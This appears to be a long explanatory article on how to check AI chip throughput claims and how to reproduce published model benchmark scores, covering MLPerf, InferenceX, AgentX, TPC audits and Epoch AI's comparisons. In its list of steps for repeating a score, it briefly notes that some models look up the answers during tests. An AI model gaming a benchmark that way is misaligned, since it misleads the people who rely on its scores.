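| Records hashes of the software and the model's weights | One version for the speed test and another for the accuracy test, a swap afterwards | What the software does |
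| Reads a power meter that the company does not control | Understated consumption | Cooling, and anything else beyond the meter |
| Repeats each run and counts every repeat | A lucky run | An error that recurs every time |
| Takes the raw logs away the same day | Later edits, flattering averages | Faults in the load generator |
| Publishes what the company refused | The impression that the analyst could see everything | The company's reasons |

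The company first declares what it claims its system can do in every configuration. For example, three models, four combinations of prompt and answer length, and eight levels of load make 96 configurations. The analyst then picks ten at random to test. If the company has overstated its figures for a fifth of the 96, the chance that all ten picks miss those is about 0.8^10, or 11%. With five picks it would be 33%, so it is better to do more runs and keep each one short.

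The analyst should write fresh prompts for the load generator, so that nobody can have prepared the answers. Some should be accuracy questions, padded to the same length as the rest. Otherwise the server could use a fast, less accurate mode for the speed test and a slower, exact one for the accuracy test. The analyst should also check that the tokens come from the chips being demonstrated and not from a nearby rack of Nvidia chips. A crude test is enough, in which an engineer switches off a tray of chips serving the model halfway through a run. If tokens keep arriving at the same rate, something else is producing them.

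Jalapeño's software was changing by the week, so a figure means little unless the analyst knows which version produced it. Recording the software's hash identifies the version without requiring the analyst to read the code, so a company can agree to this step without giving away secrets. The analyst can also record a hash of the weights. If the company has converted a public model to a format with fewer bits, this hash will not match that of the public file, and the analyst should ask to see the conversion.

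The analyst should also log the chips' clock speed. In June, OpenAI said its samples were running at the clock speed and power planned for production. A log would show whether the August figures came from chips running at that speed.

The power meter needs to cover both racks of a Jalapeño system. The chip rack draws 130 kW, according to Shan and colleagues, and the rack of host computers draws about 31 kW in production, so a meter on the chip rack alone would miss about a fifth of the total. The meter and the load generator also need synchronised clocks so that the analyst can match the energy to the tokens.

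If a test will be run several times, both sides should agree beforehand that every completed run counts, including the bad ones. Each run has to last long enough for the chips to reach a steady temperature. The company may reasonably object that a crash caused by its immature software would make a basically sound chip look bad. The analyst can address this by reporting crashes separately from slow runs.

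Raw logs record when each request went out and when each token came back, so anyone who has them can recompute the throughput, with or without counting input tokens. SemiAnalysis runs its regular tests in public, and outsiders can look up the logs. The analysts received the Jalapeño results as files from OpenAI.

**Refusals.** Shan and colleagues write that there are no AgentX runs yet, but they do not say whether they asked for one. The missing run is a mild warning about how the chip handles agents if OpenAI declined a request for it, but it means nothing if nobody asked. The analyst should also disclose whether the company read the article before publication and what changes it requested.

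Even with these steps, the company chooses the chips in the rack. A Jalapeño rack holds 128 chips in 16 trays. The analyst can pick a tray at random, which guards against one excellent chip among many poor ones, but the company could still fill the whole rack with selected chips. The protocol also doesn't ensure a fair comparison, which requires a rival system measured in the same way, preferably with the same load generator and meter.

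### Auditors who can block a result

Makers of database systems have worked under a stricter version of this arrangement for decades. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which computer and database companies founded in 1988, publishes benchmarks that measure how many transactions a system completes and what each costs. Vendors run the tests on their own machines, as OpenAI did, but they may not publish a result on the council's main benchmarks until a TPC-certified auditor has approved it.

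The auditor uses a written list to check whether the system processed the prescribed mix of transactions within the time limits, whether it kept all its completed transactions when part of it failed, and whether the price covers everything in the test. The vendor then has to publish the auditor's letter and a report detailed enough for others to repeat the test, and competitors have 60 days to challenge it.

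The vendor pays the auditor, so the auditor is not fully independent. The rules of TPC-C, the best known of the benchmarks, address this by barring auditors who would gain anything from the outcome beyond the audit fee or who have advised the vendor on performance for that benchmark.

SemiAnalysis had no such standing at OpenAI. No rule defined what a verified Jalapeño run had to include. The analysts could not have stopped OpenAI from publishing and could only have written a critical article.

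But an auditor can only enforce existing rules. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database solely to raise its score on a TPC benchmark. Oracle answered that it had followed the specification, which did not forbid such features. The council then banned features that serve only the benchmark. Audits are also slow and expensive, so they suit databases better than a chip whose software improves every week. For AI chips, a realistic first step would be to adopt the written list and the definition of independence, without the power to block publication.

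### Who marked the Olympiad proofs

Mathematics contests raise the related question of who marks the proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs and counted a score only when all three agreed. Google DeepMind submitted its model's proofs to the contest's coordinators, who marked them by the criteria they used for the students, and the Olympiad's president publicly confirmed the score.

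The difference mattered because 35 was exactly the threshold for gold that year. If an official marker had taken one point off OpenAI's proofs for a gap in an argument, the result would have been silver. OpenAI's markers were qualified, but they worked for the company making the claim and did not have the official marking scheme. But OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them, which nobody can do with a throughput figure.

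The organisers also confirmed less than the announcements suggested. They established that the proofs were correct, but said they could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power a model had used and whether a human had helped. At OpenAI's laboratory, by contrast, the analysts watched the chip at work but relied on the company for the results. Readers of a later medal claim should look for a statement from the organisers themselves and check whether it covers only the marking or also the conditions of the test.

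### What the analyst stands to gain

The Jalapeño article is a commercial product of SemiAnalysis. The first part is free, but the last part, on what the chip means for Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, is for paying subscribers. Shan and colleagues also refer readers to the firm's data models on chip volumes and prices, the cost of running AI systems, and energy. Investors and companies in the industry are the likely buyers of such data. Shan and colleagues should disclose in the free part whether OpenAI, Broadcom or Nvidia is among those buyers, but they do not.

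OpenAI also publicly supports the benchmark. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters* includes an endorsement from Peter Hoeschele, an OpenAI vice-president responsible for infrastructure, who wrote that its comparisons "cut through the noise". Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft have also endorsed the benchmark there. The chipmakers benefit because they can use good results in their advertising. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ In the Media* lists a post on Nvidia's blog that uses InferenceX data to claim up to 50 times better performance. Nvidia published the post on 16 February 2026, the same day SemiAnalysis released the new edition of the benchmark.

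None of this shows that OpenAI's help secured a favorable review. Nvidia lends SemiAnalysis far more hardware than OpenAI does, and analysts trying to please their largest helper would hardly have announced that Nvidia's software advantage was "potentially dead". Because the analysts depend on rival companies, any resulting biases may partly cancel out.

Access is the more serious problem. An analyst who gets into a laboratory that competitors cannot enter has a story to sell, which sells better if the chip is a sensation, and the analyst might not be invited back after a harsh article. These incentives would produce a bias towards excitement, whichever company is involved. The language Shan and colleagues use fits that bias fairly well. They write that Jalapeño "smokes every other chip" and describe its results on GPT-OSS as a bloodbath.

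Access also affects how the analysts judge companies that don't grant it. They write that OpenAI had let them test Jalapeño and publish the results but Nvidia had not done the same for Vera Rubin, and they take this as a sign that its software is immature. That may be right, but Nvidia could have other reasons. If analysts routinely treat a lack of access as a bad result, companies have a motive to allow testing on whatever terms they can get.

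SemiAnalysis has a good reply to much of this. Its *InferenceX* describes the benchmark as independent, vendor-neutral and reproducible, and anyone can inspect and run the code. The firm sells data to both buyers and makers of chips, and would lose customers if they caught it favouring one of them. It has published unwelcome findings about companies that help it, such as AMD, whose software it criticised at length in February. The analysts' own list of caveats covers everything a sceptic needs to know about the visit to OpenAI, including who supplied the numbers.

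However, open methods restrain bias only when someone else can repeat the test. SemiAnalysis says that InferenceX covers chips "that are actually available to the ML community", and Jalapeño is not one of them. For this result, readers depend on SemiAnalysis' reputation, which is a weaker safeguard because a mistake may not be discovered for years, if ever. It seems reasonable to believe the analysts about what they saw and to discount their enthusiasm. They could help readers do this by publishing the files OpenAI sent them and noting which runs they watched.

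## Running a chip test independently

OpenAI keeps Jalapeño for itself, but anyone can buy or rent most competing chips and test them without an invitation to the maker's laboratory. Buyers in 2026 could use four kinds of test.

Chip tests include MLPerf, from the MLCommons consortium of chipmakers, cloud companies and universities, and SemiAnalysis' InferenceX. Another, AA-AgentPerf, counts how many AI agents a machine can serve at once. It first appeared in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). Laboratory reports are another kind of test. *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform*, by Lewis, Fellows and Moccari (2026) for the testing firm Signal65, compares the two chips.

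| | MLPerf | InferenceX | AA-AgentPerf | Signal65's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the chips | The vendor that enters | Chipmakers and cloud companies | Not stated at launch | Two cloud companies |
| Who tunes the software | The vendor | Chipmakers, open-source developers, SemiAnalysis | The chipmaker, or Artificial Analysis if the maker has sent nothing | Signal65 |
| Who runs the test | The vendor | SemiAnalysis | Artificial Analysis | Signal65 |
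| Who checks it | Rival vendors, and an auditor for a few entries | Anyone who reads the public logs | Artificial Analysis | Nobody outside Signal65 |
| Who pays | The vendor, plus members' fees | SemiAnalysis and the lenders | Not stated at launch | AMD |

Who tunes the software matters about as much as who runs the test. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf's training benchmark, AMD sped up unchanged hardware by about 20% and Nvidia by 20 to 85%, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Many of the leads chipmakers advertise are smaller than these gains.

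### MLPerf

An entry in MLPerf Inference, the part of the suite that covers serving, goes through these steps:

1. Working groups of MLCommons members choose the models, the accuracy each must reach and the time limits.
2. A vendor tunes its own machine and runs the test with MLCommons' load generator, which it may not alter.
3. By a common deadline, it hands in its logs, its code and a description of the system.
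4. For some weeks, the vendors inspect one another's entries and raise objections, and a committee rules on them.
5. MLCommons publishes all the results on one day.
6. An auditor examines one or two entries more closely afterwards.

In the closed division, every vendor runs the same model. Vendors may store the weights in fewer bits but may not retrain them, so any difference between two entries comes from the machines and their software. In the open division, vendors may change the model, which makes the results hard to compare.

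Each entry also has a category showing whether customers can get the system. "Available" systems are on sale or for rent now, and "preview" systems should become available within about six months. The third category covers research, development and internal systems, which would include Jalapeño. A buyer should normally compare only closed, available results.

Vendors set up and run their own MLPerf tests, so the benchmark, which Hardwareluxx calls independent, is independent only in how the results are checked. Rival vendors make good reviewers because they know the tricks and lose sales if a competitor's trick succeeds. In the first inference round, in 2019, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLCommons released 166 of those results.

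Rivals may be less willing to object to a trick they all use. They also help write the tests. MLCommons (2026) names engineers from Dell and AMD as chairs of the inference group, and MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) credits staff of Nvidia, AMD, Dell and the benchmarking firm Krai with creating new tests for the April round. Chipmakers probably understand the workloads better than anyone else, and with several of them involved, no single one can easily skew a test to its own advantage.

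Formal audits are rare. Under the long-standing rules for inference, the organisers draw one entry by lot, and the review committee may pick one more. The auditor must have no conflict of interest and gets about two days on the machine. Only closed, available entries qualify, so an audit cannot cover a chip that its maker has announced but does not yet sell.

If an objection to a vendor's entry is upheld before publication, the vendor must correct the entry, move it to the open division or withdraw it. MLCommons can also mark a result as invalid after publication. SPEC, an older body that publishes benchmarks for ordinary processors and was one of the models for MLCommons' methods, made the best-known late correction of this kind. In 2024, it put a notice on more than 2,600 published results after finding that Intel's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at one of the test programs. Many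 of those results had been public for over a year, and customers may have bought servers because of them.

MLPerf's bigger weakness is that vendors choose what to enter. In April 2026, only Nvidia's platform had results for every model. AMD entered no results for DeepSeek R1, the most advanced of them, but told Kim that it intended to enter some later (*Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*). Google did not enter its current chip. It took part in the November training round, but Hardwareluxx found only one test there that allowed a clean comparison of all three vendors, with eight chips in each system. Nvidia's largest entry had 10,240 GB300s, while the largest with AMD's MI355X had 128. A missing result doesn't prove that a chip is slow, but it is reasonable to ask the vendor about it.

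Some MLPerf entries partly replicate a chipmaker's own results. In April, nine companies that build or rent out AMD systems submitted results within 4% of AMD's, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, so AMD probably did not use a specially selected machine. However, these companies probably used much of AMD's software and advice, and they want to sell the same chips.

Vendors also advertise figures they calculate from reviewed results. After the July round of MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark that tests a model through its network interface, the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) said it had the highest DeepSeek R1 throughput per chip among systems of the same type. According to a footnote, MLCommons verified the system's total throughput but not the per-chip figure of 6,496 tokens a second, which CoreWeave calculated by dividing the total by 68. A customer who pays for all 72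 chips in the GB200 NVL72 rack gets 6,135 tokens a second per chip, about 6% less.

Two submission rounds a year are too few for software that changes weekly. MLCommons (2026) therefore announced that vendors could submit Endpoints results at any time from the second quarter of 2026, with peer review and audits unchanged. Getting rivals to inspect entries throughout the year may be harder than getting them to inspect one batch before a deadline.

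### InferenceX and AgentX

For InferenceX, SemiAnalysis writes a script for every combination of chip, model and software and keeps it in a public code repository. An automated service runs the script on the real machine and shows the log live. SemiAnalysis also publishes the response times, token counts and power readings, and links each point on the results chart to its run. It used to repeat the tests every night, but there are now too many combinations, so it repeats a test when something in that combination changes. The results stay online but the logs disappear after 90 days, so a buyer who may want to dispute a figure later should save the log.

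SemiAnalysis mostly follows the published instructions for vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models. A customer who follows the same instructions should get roughly the same speed. InferenceX also includes the chipmakers' own programs, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and AMD's ATOM. Results from those programs are a better guide to what the chip can do when experts run it.

Until August 2026, the benchmark sent only unrelated requests of fixed length. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) then introduced a workload recorded from real programming agents. SemiAnalysis had logged about 8,000 of its staff's sessions with Claude Code and similar tools, which had cost more than $3 million in tokens, and it published 393 of them. To protect its employees, it removed the text but kept a record of each request's length, which parts repeated earlier requests, the pauses while a tool ran,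 and when the agent started helper agents. A replay program fills in synthetic text in place of the original.

The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Nearly all of the input repeats what the model has already read in the same conversation. A server that still holds the results in its KV cache can skip that part, whereas a server that has lost them must process everything again:

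- with 96% of the input in the cache, 142,000 × 0.04 ≈ 5,700 tokens to process
- with 29% in the cache, 142,000 × 0.71 ≈ 101,000 tokens, about 18 times as many

In one test, on an Nvidia GB200 system running the MiniMax M3 model, Quilici and colleagues calculated that a cache hit rate of 96% was possible. But conversations kept returning to a chip that did not hold their cache, and the actual rate was 28.8%.

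A test with unrelated 8,000-token requests cannot detect this fault, because it never reuses a cache. It mainly measures how fast the chip calculates and reads its memory. AgentX also measures how well the software keeps caches, finds them again, and moves them to ordinary server memory when the chip is full. A chip that calculates quickly but has immature cache software can therefore do well on the first test and still do badly on AgentX. For example, AMD had designed its ATOM software for single requests, and on one AgentX run it found only 5.6% of the input in its cache. A fix raised this to 96% without changing the chip.

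The ranking of some Nvidia systems also changed. Racks of 72 linked chips cost more than ordinary servers but usually make up for it with higher throughput. On MiniMax M3, the ordinary servers did more work per dollar, partly because the program that assigns conversations to chips could not keep up.

Nvidia did better overall on AgentX. On Qwen3.5, with SGLang on both sides, Nvidia's throughput was over 20 times AMD's at 90 tokens a second per user. Quilici and colleagues also found several fixed-length tests in which AMD's MI355X came out ahead. Some AgentX rankings were very recent. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X had been about level with Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar until an update to vLLM put the B200 in front on 21 August, three days before SemiAnalysis published.

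AgentX also has limits. The sessions come from one company's staff, and most buyers' agents will behave somewhat differently. Nvidia maintains AIPerf, the program that replays the sessions, although SemiAnalysis keeps its own copy of the code so that it can accept changes from others. Synthetic text distorts the results of speculative decoding, because a draft model guesses unusually well or badly on it. SemiAnalysis therefore measures the draft model's success rate on separate programming tasks and imposes that rate in the test. The rules are still changing. The measured part of a run lasted one hour in August, but the default was 30 minutes by late November, so it is safest to compare results from the same version.

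### Artificial Analysis and the untuned entry

Artificial Analysis regularly measures the speed of commercial services that sell access to models. This requires only a paid account and shows the speed customers get. The results reveal little about the chips, because a slow service may be running on fast chips that are each shared by too many users.

For AA-AgentPerf, the firm turned the service levels it had observed into targets. The easiest target for DeepSeek V4 Pro requires three-quarters of requests to receive at least 20 tokens a second and 95% to get their first token within 10 seconds. The tester replays recorded programming sessions and doubles the number of simulated agents until the machine misses the target. It then searches between the last success and the first failure for the highest number that passes. Dividing that number by the chips' measured power gives agents per megawatt,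 which excludes the power used by host computers, networks and cooling. The firm gives vendors a sample for tuning but keeps the test sessions secret, so vendors cannot prepare for the exact requests.

*NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that, at the 20-token target, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack served 91,507 agents per megawatt and a server with eight MI355X chips served 3,551. The article's site labels Callahan a "Forkast mind", which suggests that software wrote it, so the exact figures are worth checking against Artificial Analysis' own charts. Callahan also writes that Nvidia collaborated on the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis says only that it worked for a year with AI chip companies, among others.

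Nvidia's system came to about 11 watts of chip power per agent, against 282 for AMD's MI355X, a 26-fold gap. But Nvidia tuned its own entry, while Artificial Analysis configured the MI355X itself because it had no configuration from AMD. Artificial Analysis warned that the MI355X might have more room for improvement than the systems that vendors had tuned.

Another result from the same test suggests that AMD's software had a lot of room to improve. Callahan puts the GB300's lead over Nvidia's older H200 at roughly 20 times, which gives the H200 about 4,600 agents per megawatt. The MI355X would then be less efficient than a chip that came out a year earlier and has half as much memory. The hardware alone is unlikely to explain that. In August, Quilici and colleagues ran the same model and judged the MI355X reasonably competitive with the B200 and B300, while the H200 could not keep up with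 any of them at high throughput. The workloads differ, and part of the GB300's lead surely comes from linking 72 chips, but much of its 26-fold lead over the MI355X probably reflected the state of AMD's software in June.

An untuned entry shows that the system can perform at least as well as the reported result. Anyone can copy the published configuration and should get a similar result. The entry doesn't show how much better the system could do, so dividing one chip's tuned result by another's untuned result does not give the ratio of the two chips' performance.

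The untuned figure may still be closer to what customers without AMD's help would have got in June. But then the GB300 should also run in a configuration that an outsider built. A tester could separate the hardware's performance from the effect of the maker's help by publishing two results for each chip, one with standard software and one with the maker's tuning. The difference would show how much a customer depends on the maker.

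The H200 entry, which Artificial Analysis built, was also untuned. Nvidia used it as the baseline when it announced that the GB300 served "20x more agents per megawatt" than its previous generation. Nvidia knows the H200 better than anyone and could have submitted a better configuration, but a faster H200 would have made the GB300's improvement look smaller.

### The Signal65 report

On 21 July 2026, Signal65 published a comparison that favoured AMD. The web version states that AMD commissioned the research, but the front page of the full report says "in partnership with". Lewis and colleagues should have stated there too that AMD commissioned it, because people will share the full report without the web page. They do disclose that Signal65 also works for other companies named in the report.

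They rented one server with eight MI355Xs from TensorWave, a cloud company that specialises in AMD chips, and one with eight B200s from RunPod. Over two and a half weeks they sent both servers requests of fixed length, with up to 256 in progress at once. The throughput figures below are medians across all settings for each model.

| Model | MI355X throughput relative to B200 | MI355X tokens per dollar relative to B200 |
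|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.27 | 2.11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.86 | 1.42 |

The work is fairly transparent. Lewis and colleagues list the software versions and print nearly every result. They point out that the program they used to load-test the B200 on GPT-OSS gives results 5 to 17% too high, which favors Nvidia. They also left out one run in which the B200 had not warmed up, although including it would have made AMD look better.

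They describe the software as like for like, but on two of the three models AMD's chip ran a development build of vLLM (0.23.1), while Nvidia's ran older releases (0.22.1 and 0.21.0). vLLM improves quickly, so a few weeks of development could affect the results.

The response times also look odd. Lewis and colleagues say that the MI355X can serve about twice as many users of a chatbot before the slowest 1% of answers take longer than 15 seconds. A reader can check such figures against the throughput:

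- average time per request ≈ requests in progress × tokens per request ÷ tokens per second

With four requests at a time on Qwen3-Next, each with 5,000 tokens in and 500 out, this gives an average of 4 × 5,500 ÷ 7,467 = 2.9 seconds per request for the MI355X. Its slowest 1% took 3.0 seconds or more, so nearly all its answers took about the same time. The B200 averaged 3.5 seconds, but its slowest 1% took at least 6.0, so something delayed a few of its requests. The cause may be a weakness in the B200 or its software, but a slow start to each run would produce the same pattern and would also have lowered the B200's throughput. Repeating the test with a longer warm-up would show whether a slow start was the cause.

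The claims about cost depend on rental prices. Lewis and colleagues averaged the prices of three clouds for each chip, but of those, only Vultr and Oracle rent out both chips. The table shows the recalculated result for Kimi, the model on which AMD's chip was slower.

| Source of the prices | MI355X, per hour | B200, per hour | MI355X tokens per dollar relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vultr | $2.59 | $3.50 | 1.16 |
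| Oracle | $8.60 | $14.00 | 1.40 |
| The two clouds used in the test | $2.95 | $5.89 | 1.72 |
| Signal65's averages | $4.71 | $7.80 | 1.42 |

AMD delivers more tokens per dollar at every price, but its lead is 16% for a Vultr customer and 72% for someone who compares the two servers in the test.

### Why Signal65 and AgentX disagree

A month after Signal65 found for AMD, AgentX mostly found for Nvidia.

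| | Signal65, July | AgentX, August |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Separate, 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in | Long conversations, median 142,000 tokens in |
| Largest model | Kimi K2.6, about 1 trillion weights | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights |
| Nvidia systems | B200 | B200, B300, and racks of GB200 and GB300 |
| Cost | Average rental price | Estimated cost of owning and running the system |
| Main figure | Median ratio over all settings | Throughput at each speed or response time |

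Prices explain only a little of the disagreement. Signal65's average prices favor AMD, but AMD still wins on all three models at Vultr's prices. Cheaper AMD chips also wouldn't reverse AMD's worst AgentX results. Quilici and colleagues calculated that, on GLM 5.3 with SGLang at 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia would be cheaper even if the AMD chip were free, because the buyer would still have to pay for power and space.

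The result of a chip comparison depends on which settings are counted and how they are averaged. A median over all settings gives the same weight to a server with 4 requests as to one with 256, though few buyers run both. On Kimi K2.6, the MI355X was slower in 15 of the 20 settings that Signal65 counted. The five where it was faster all had many simultaneous requests and long inputs or outputs, and in one of them it was almost twice as fast. With a geometric mean instead of a median, AMD's deficit shrinks from 14% to 4%. The AgentX figure of "free hardware" has the opposite problem, since it comes from a single high speed per user at which AMD's software performs especially badly.

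The main causes are workload and software, which are hard to separate. AMD's MI355X has over 50% more memory than the B200. This was a clear advantage in Signal65's tests, because the B200 ran out of room for caches when many long requests arrived together. Agents need even more cache, but in most cases the MI355X did not do even better on AgentX, because the software could not use the memory well for long conversations or move caches efficiently to the host computer.

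A result on GLM 5.3 supports this explanation. With SGLang, Nvidia's cost advantage was up to fivefold. With ATOM, AMD's own program, the MI355X beat even the GB300 rack per dollar over part of the range, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*. SemiAnalysis used a somewhat different measure of speed there, but the same chip and workload. Signal65 reported AMD's largest lead on GPT-OSS, the one model for which it used ATOM. Quilici and colleagues say that most AI laboratories won't use ATOM in production because it lacks many features. For those laboratories, the relevant results are the ones with SGLang and vLLM, which are much worse for AMD.

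Both tests' results were correct for what they measured. In the summer of 2026, the MI355X could have been a sensible purchase for summarising thousands of short documents, but Nvidia's chips would usually have been better for serving programming agents with standard open-source software.

### Choosing a method for a purchase

Published tests are good enough for a shortlist. MLPerf's closed, available results are the most carefully checked, so a buyer can use them to check whether a vendor's figures are honest, if the vendor entered the relevant model. InferenceX is better for comparing speed at a particular level of service, with software the buyer will actually use. AA-AgentPerf is useful to a buyer with a fixed amount of power for running agents, as long as the same kind of tester tuned both entries. A commissioned report can supply detailed tables, but the client usually helps choose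 the rival and the workloads, so the buyer should ignore the summary and find the rows closest to their own use.

A buyer placing a large order should run a test too. At the prices Signal65 collected, renting one eight-chip server of each type for a week costs from about $8,000 at Vultr to $30,000 at Oracle. The engineers' time will cost more, but the total is still small compared with an order worth millions.

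The buyer can record the pattern of their own traffic without the text, as SemiAnalysis did, and replay it on both servers. A company with no traffic yet can use AgentX, which is free and runs against any server with a standard network interface. The first run should use the same version of standard software on both machines. Then each chipmaker gets the same number of days to improve its result, and the buyer checks that the answers are still correct. The final comparison should use the prices in the actual offers. A tuned result is worth paying for only if the chipmaker hands over the configuration and promises to maintain it.

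A buyer who rents the chips for a week will not learn how often they fail or how a cluster of thousands behaves. To find out, the buyer has to talk to existing customers or order in stages.

### Chips that outsiders cannot buy

If a company keeps a chip for itself, outsiders can still measure the service that runs on it. They might find that OpenAI's models answer faster after Jalapeño goes into use. But they could not tell whether the chip caused the improvement, because OpenAI might have changed the model, the software or the number of users per chip at the same time.

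The company could enter MLPerf's category for internal systems. Rivals would then inspect its code and logs, which no one outside OpenAI could do for the August figures. The entry would not qualify for an audit.

A remote test would be more informative, and the company wouldn't have to let anyone into its building. It would load a public model onto the chip and give a tester the network address. MLCommons writes of its Endpoints benchmark, "If it has an API, we can measure it." The tester could run AgentX or a secret set of sessions, time the answers and check their accuracy without the company's help, which would make the speed test independent. But the tester could not see how many chips were in use, what kind they were or how much power they drew, so figures per chip or per watt would still require a visit with a power meter.

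The publisher should always state who ran the test. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis listed Jalapeño among the chips on its InferenceX page and stated there that every data point comes from a public, automated run. In August, however, OpenAI had supplied all the Jalapeño numbers. If SemiAnalysis has not run the chip itself since then, those results are an exception that the page does not mention.

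## Repeating a model's benchmark score

Most AI companies sell access to their models, so anyone with a paid account can rerun a benchmark, but it is hard to run the same test the company ran. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of only 198 multiple-choice questions. Four popular programs for running it use different prompts. Their default temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, range from 0 to 1.

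A tester who wants to repeat a published score should work in this order:

1. Get the model the company tested, with the same settings. These include the exact version, the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) and the maximum length of an answer. The company may have tested a version that it never released, as Meta did with Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard. How the tester connects to the model matters too. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between two interfaces to the same model.
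2. Fix the harness and the computing budget before the first run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The budget can be in tokens or money. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave every model $300 per problem.
3. Use questions the company has not seen. This is difficult with a commercial model, because the questions pass through the company's servers during the test. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, requires companies to agree not to keep the data, but still calls its test set only "semi-private".
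4. Read the transcripts. Some models look up the answers. Others get a zero because the connection timed out, which says nothing about their ability.
5. Report the uncertainty, the number of runs and any questions left out. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of technical problems.

A tester who gets a lower score than the company should first suspect their own set-up. Epoch AI found that faults at the services that host models cause the most errors, especially with new models, which are the ones people most want tested. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. In one case the reasoning setting did not reach the host, so three levels of effort produced the same performance.

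### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with those reported by the developers for eight models, including GPT-5. It used the best model it had tested from each developer and calculated z, the difference between the two scores divided by the standard error of Epoch's score. Epoch would have counted a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 as a significant difference.

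| Model | Company's score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

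None of the differences between Epoch's scores and the companies' scores is significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. Of the other seven scores, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across the seven is 1.1 points. That gap is too small to show that the companies exaggerated, and a company probably knows the best settings for its own model, which could also explain a higher score.

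The study is good evidence that large companies don't invent their GPQA scores, but much weaker evidence about other benchmarks. GPQA is simple to run, so a company can gain little from a clever harness. The questions are also old and widely available. If a developer had trained its model on them, its own score and the independent one would both be too high and would still agree.

Epoch AI also looked at only one model per developer. Elsewhere, Epoch reports that its 16 runs of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version released in October 2024 averaged 55% on the same benchmark, give or take 3 points, while Anthropic had claimed 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not find the exact cause because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

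### How large a difference is more than chance

Suppose a model gets 90% of the 198 questions right:

- standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 198) ≈ 2.1 percentage points
- 95% interval ≈ 90 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or about 86 to 94%

The interval shows how far the score might move on a fresh set of 198 similar questions.

Now suppose that model A answers 178 questions correctly (89.9%) and model B answers 186 (93.9%). The usual test treats the two scores as independent:

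- standard error of the difference = √(2.14² + 1.70²) ≈ 2.7 points
- z = 4.0 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 1.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.14

If the models were equally good, a gap this large would turn up about one time in seven, so the test doesn't show that B is better. With independent samples, a difference between 90% and 92% would need almost 1,600 questions per model to be statistically significant.

But A and B answered the same questions, so a better test uses only those that just one of them got right. If B alone was right on 10 questions and A alone on 2, the p-value is 0.04. If the split was 14 to 6, it is 0.12. Both cases give the same overall scores, so a reader needs the results for each question to tell them apart.

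Leaderboards seldom show any of this. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, the same model at another reasoning setting second with 96.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 95.3%. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so third place is two questions behind first.

When a tester repeats a company's benchmark, the model and the questions are the same both times, so only randomness in the model's answers can make the scores differ by chance. For a score of 90%, this randomness adds a standard error of at most 2.1 percentage points to a single run and at most 0.5 to an average of 16 runs. If the company and the tester both averaged 16 runs, a gap of 1.5 points would be statistically significant.

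Epoch's comparison could have been much more sensitive. Its standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points are far too large to come from random variation in a model's answers over 16 runs, Epoch's usual number, so they must mostly reflect the choice of questions. Epoch and the companies used the same questions, so the comparison could have excluded that source of error, but Epoch would have needed to know how many runs each company's figure was based on.

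### o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a company's score and an independent one was on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days.

OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said that existing models scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing per problem. Days after OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch reported that it scored about 10% on FrontierMath.

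With 180 problems in one test and 290 in the other, a gap of 15 points is about four standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. But the two tests differed in almost everything else:

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of o3 | Unreleased preview | Public release |
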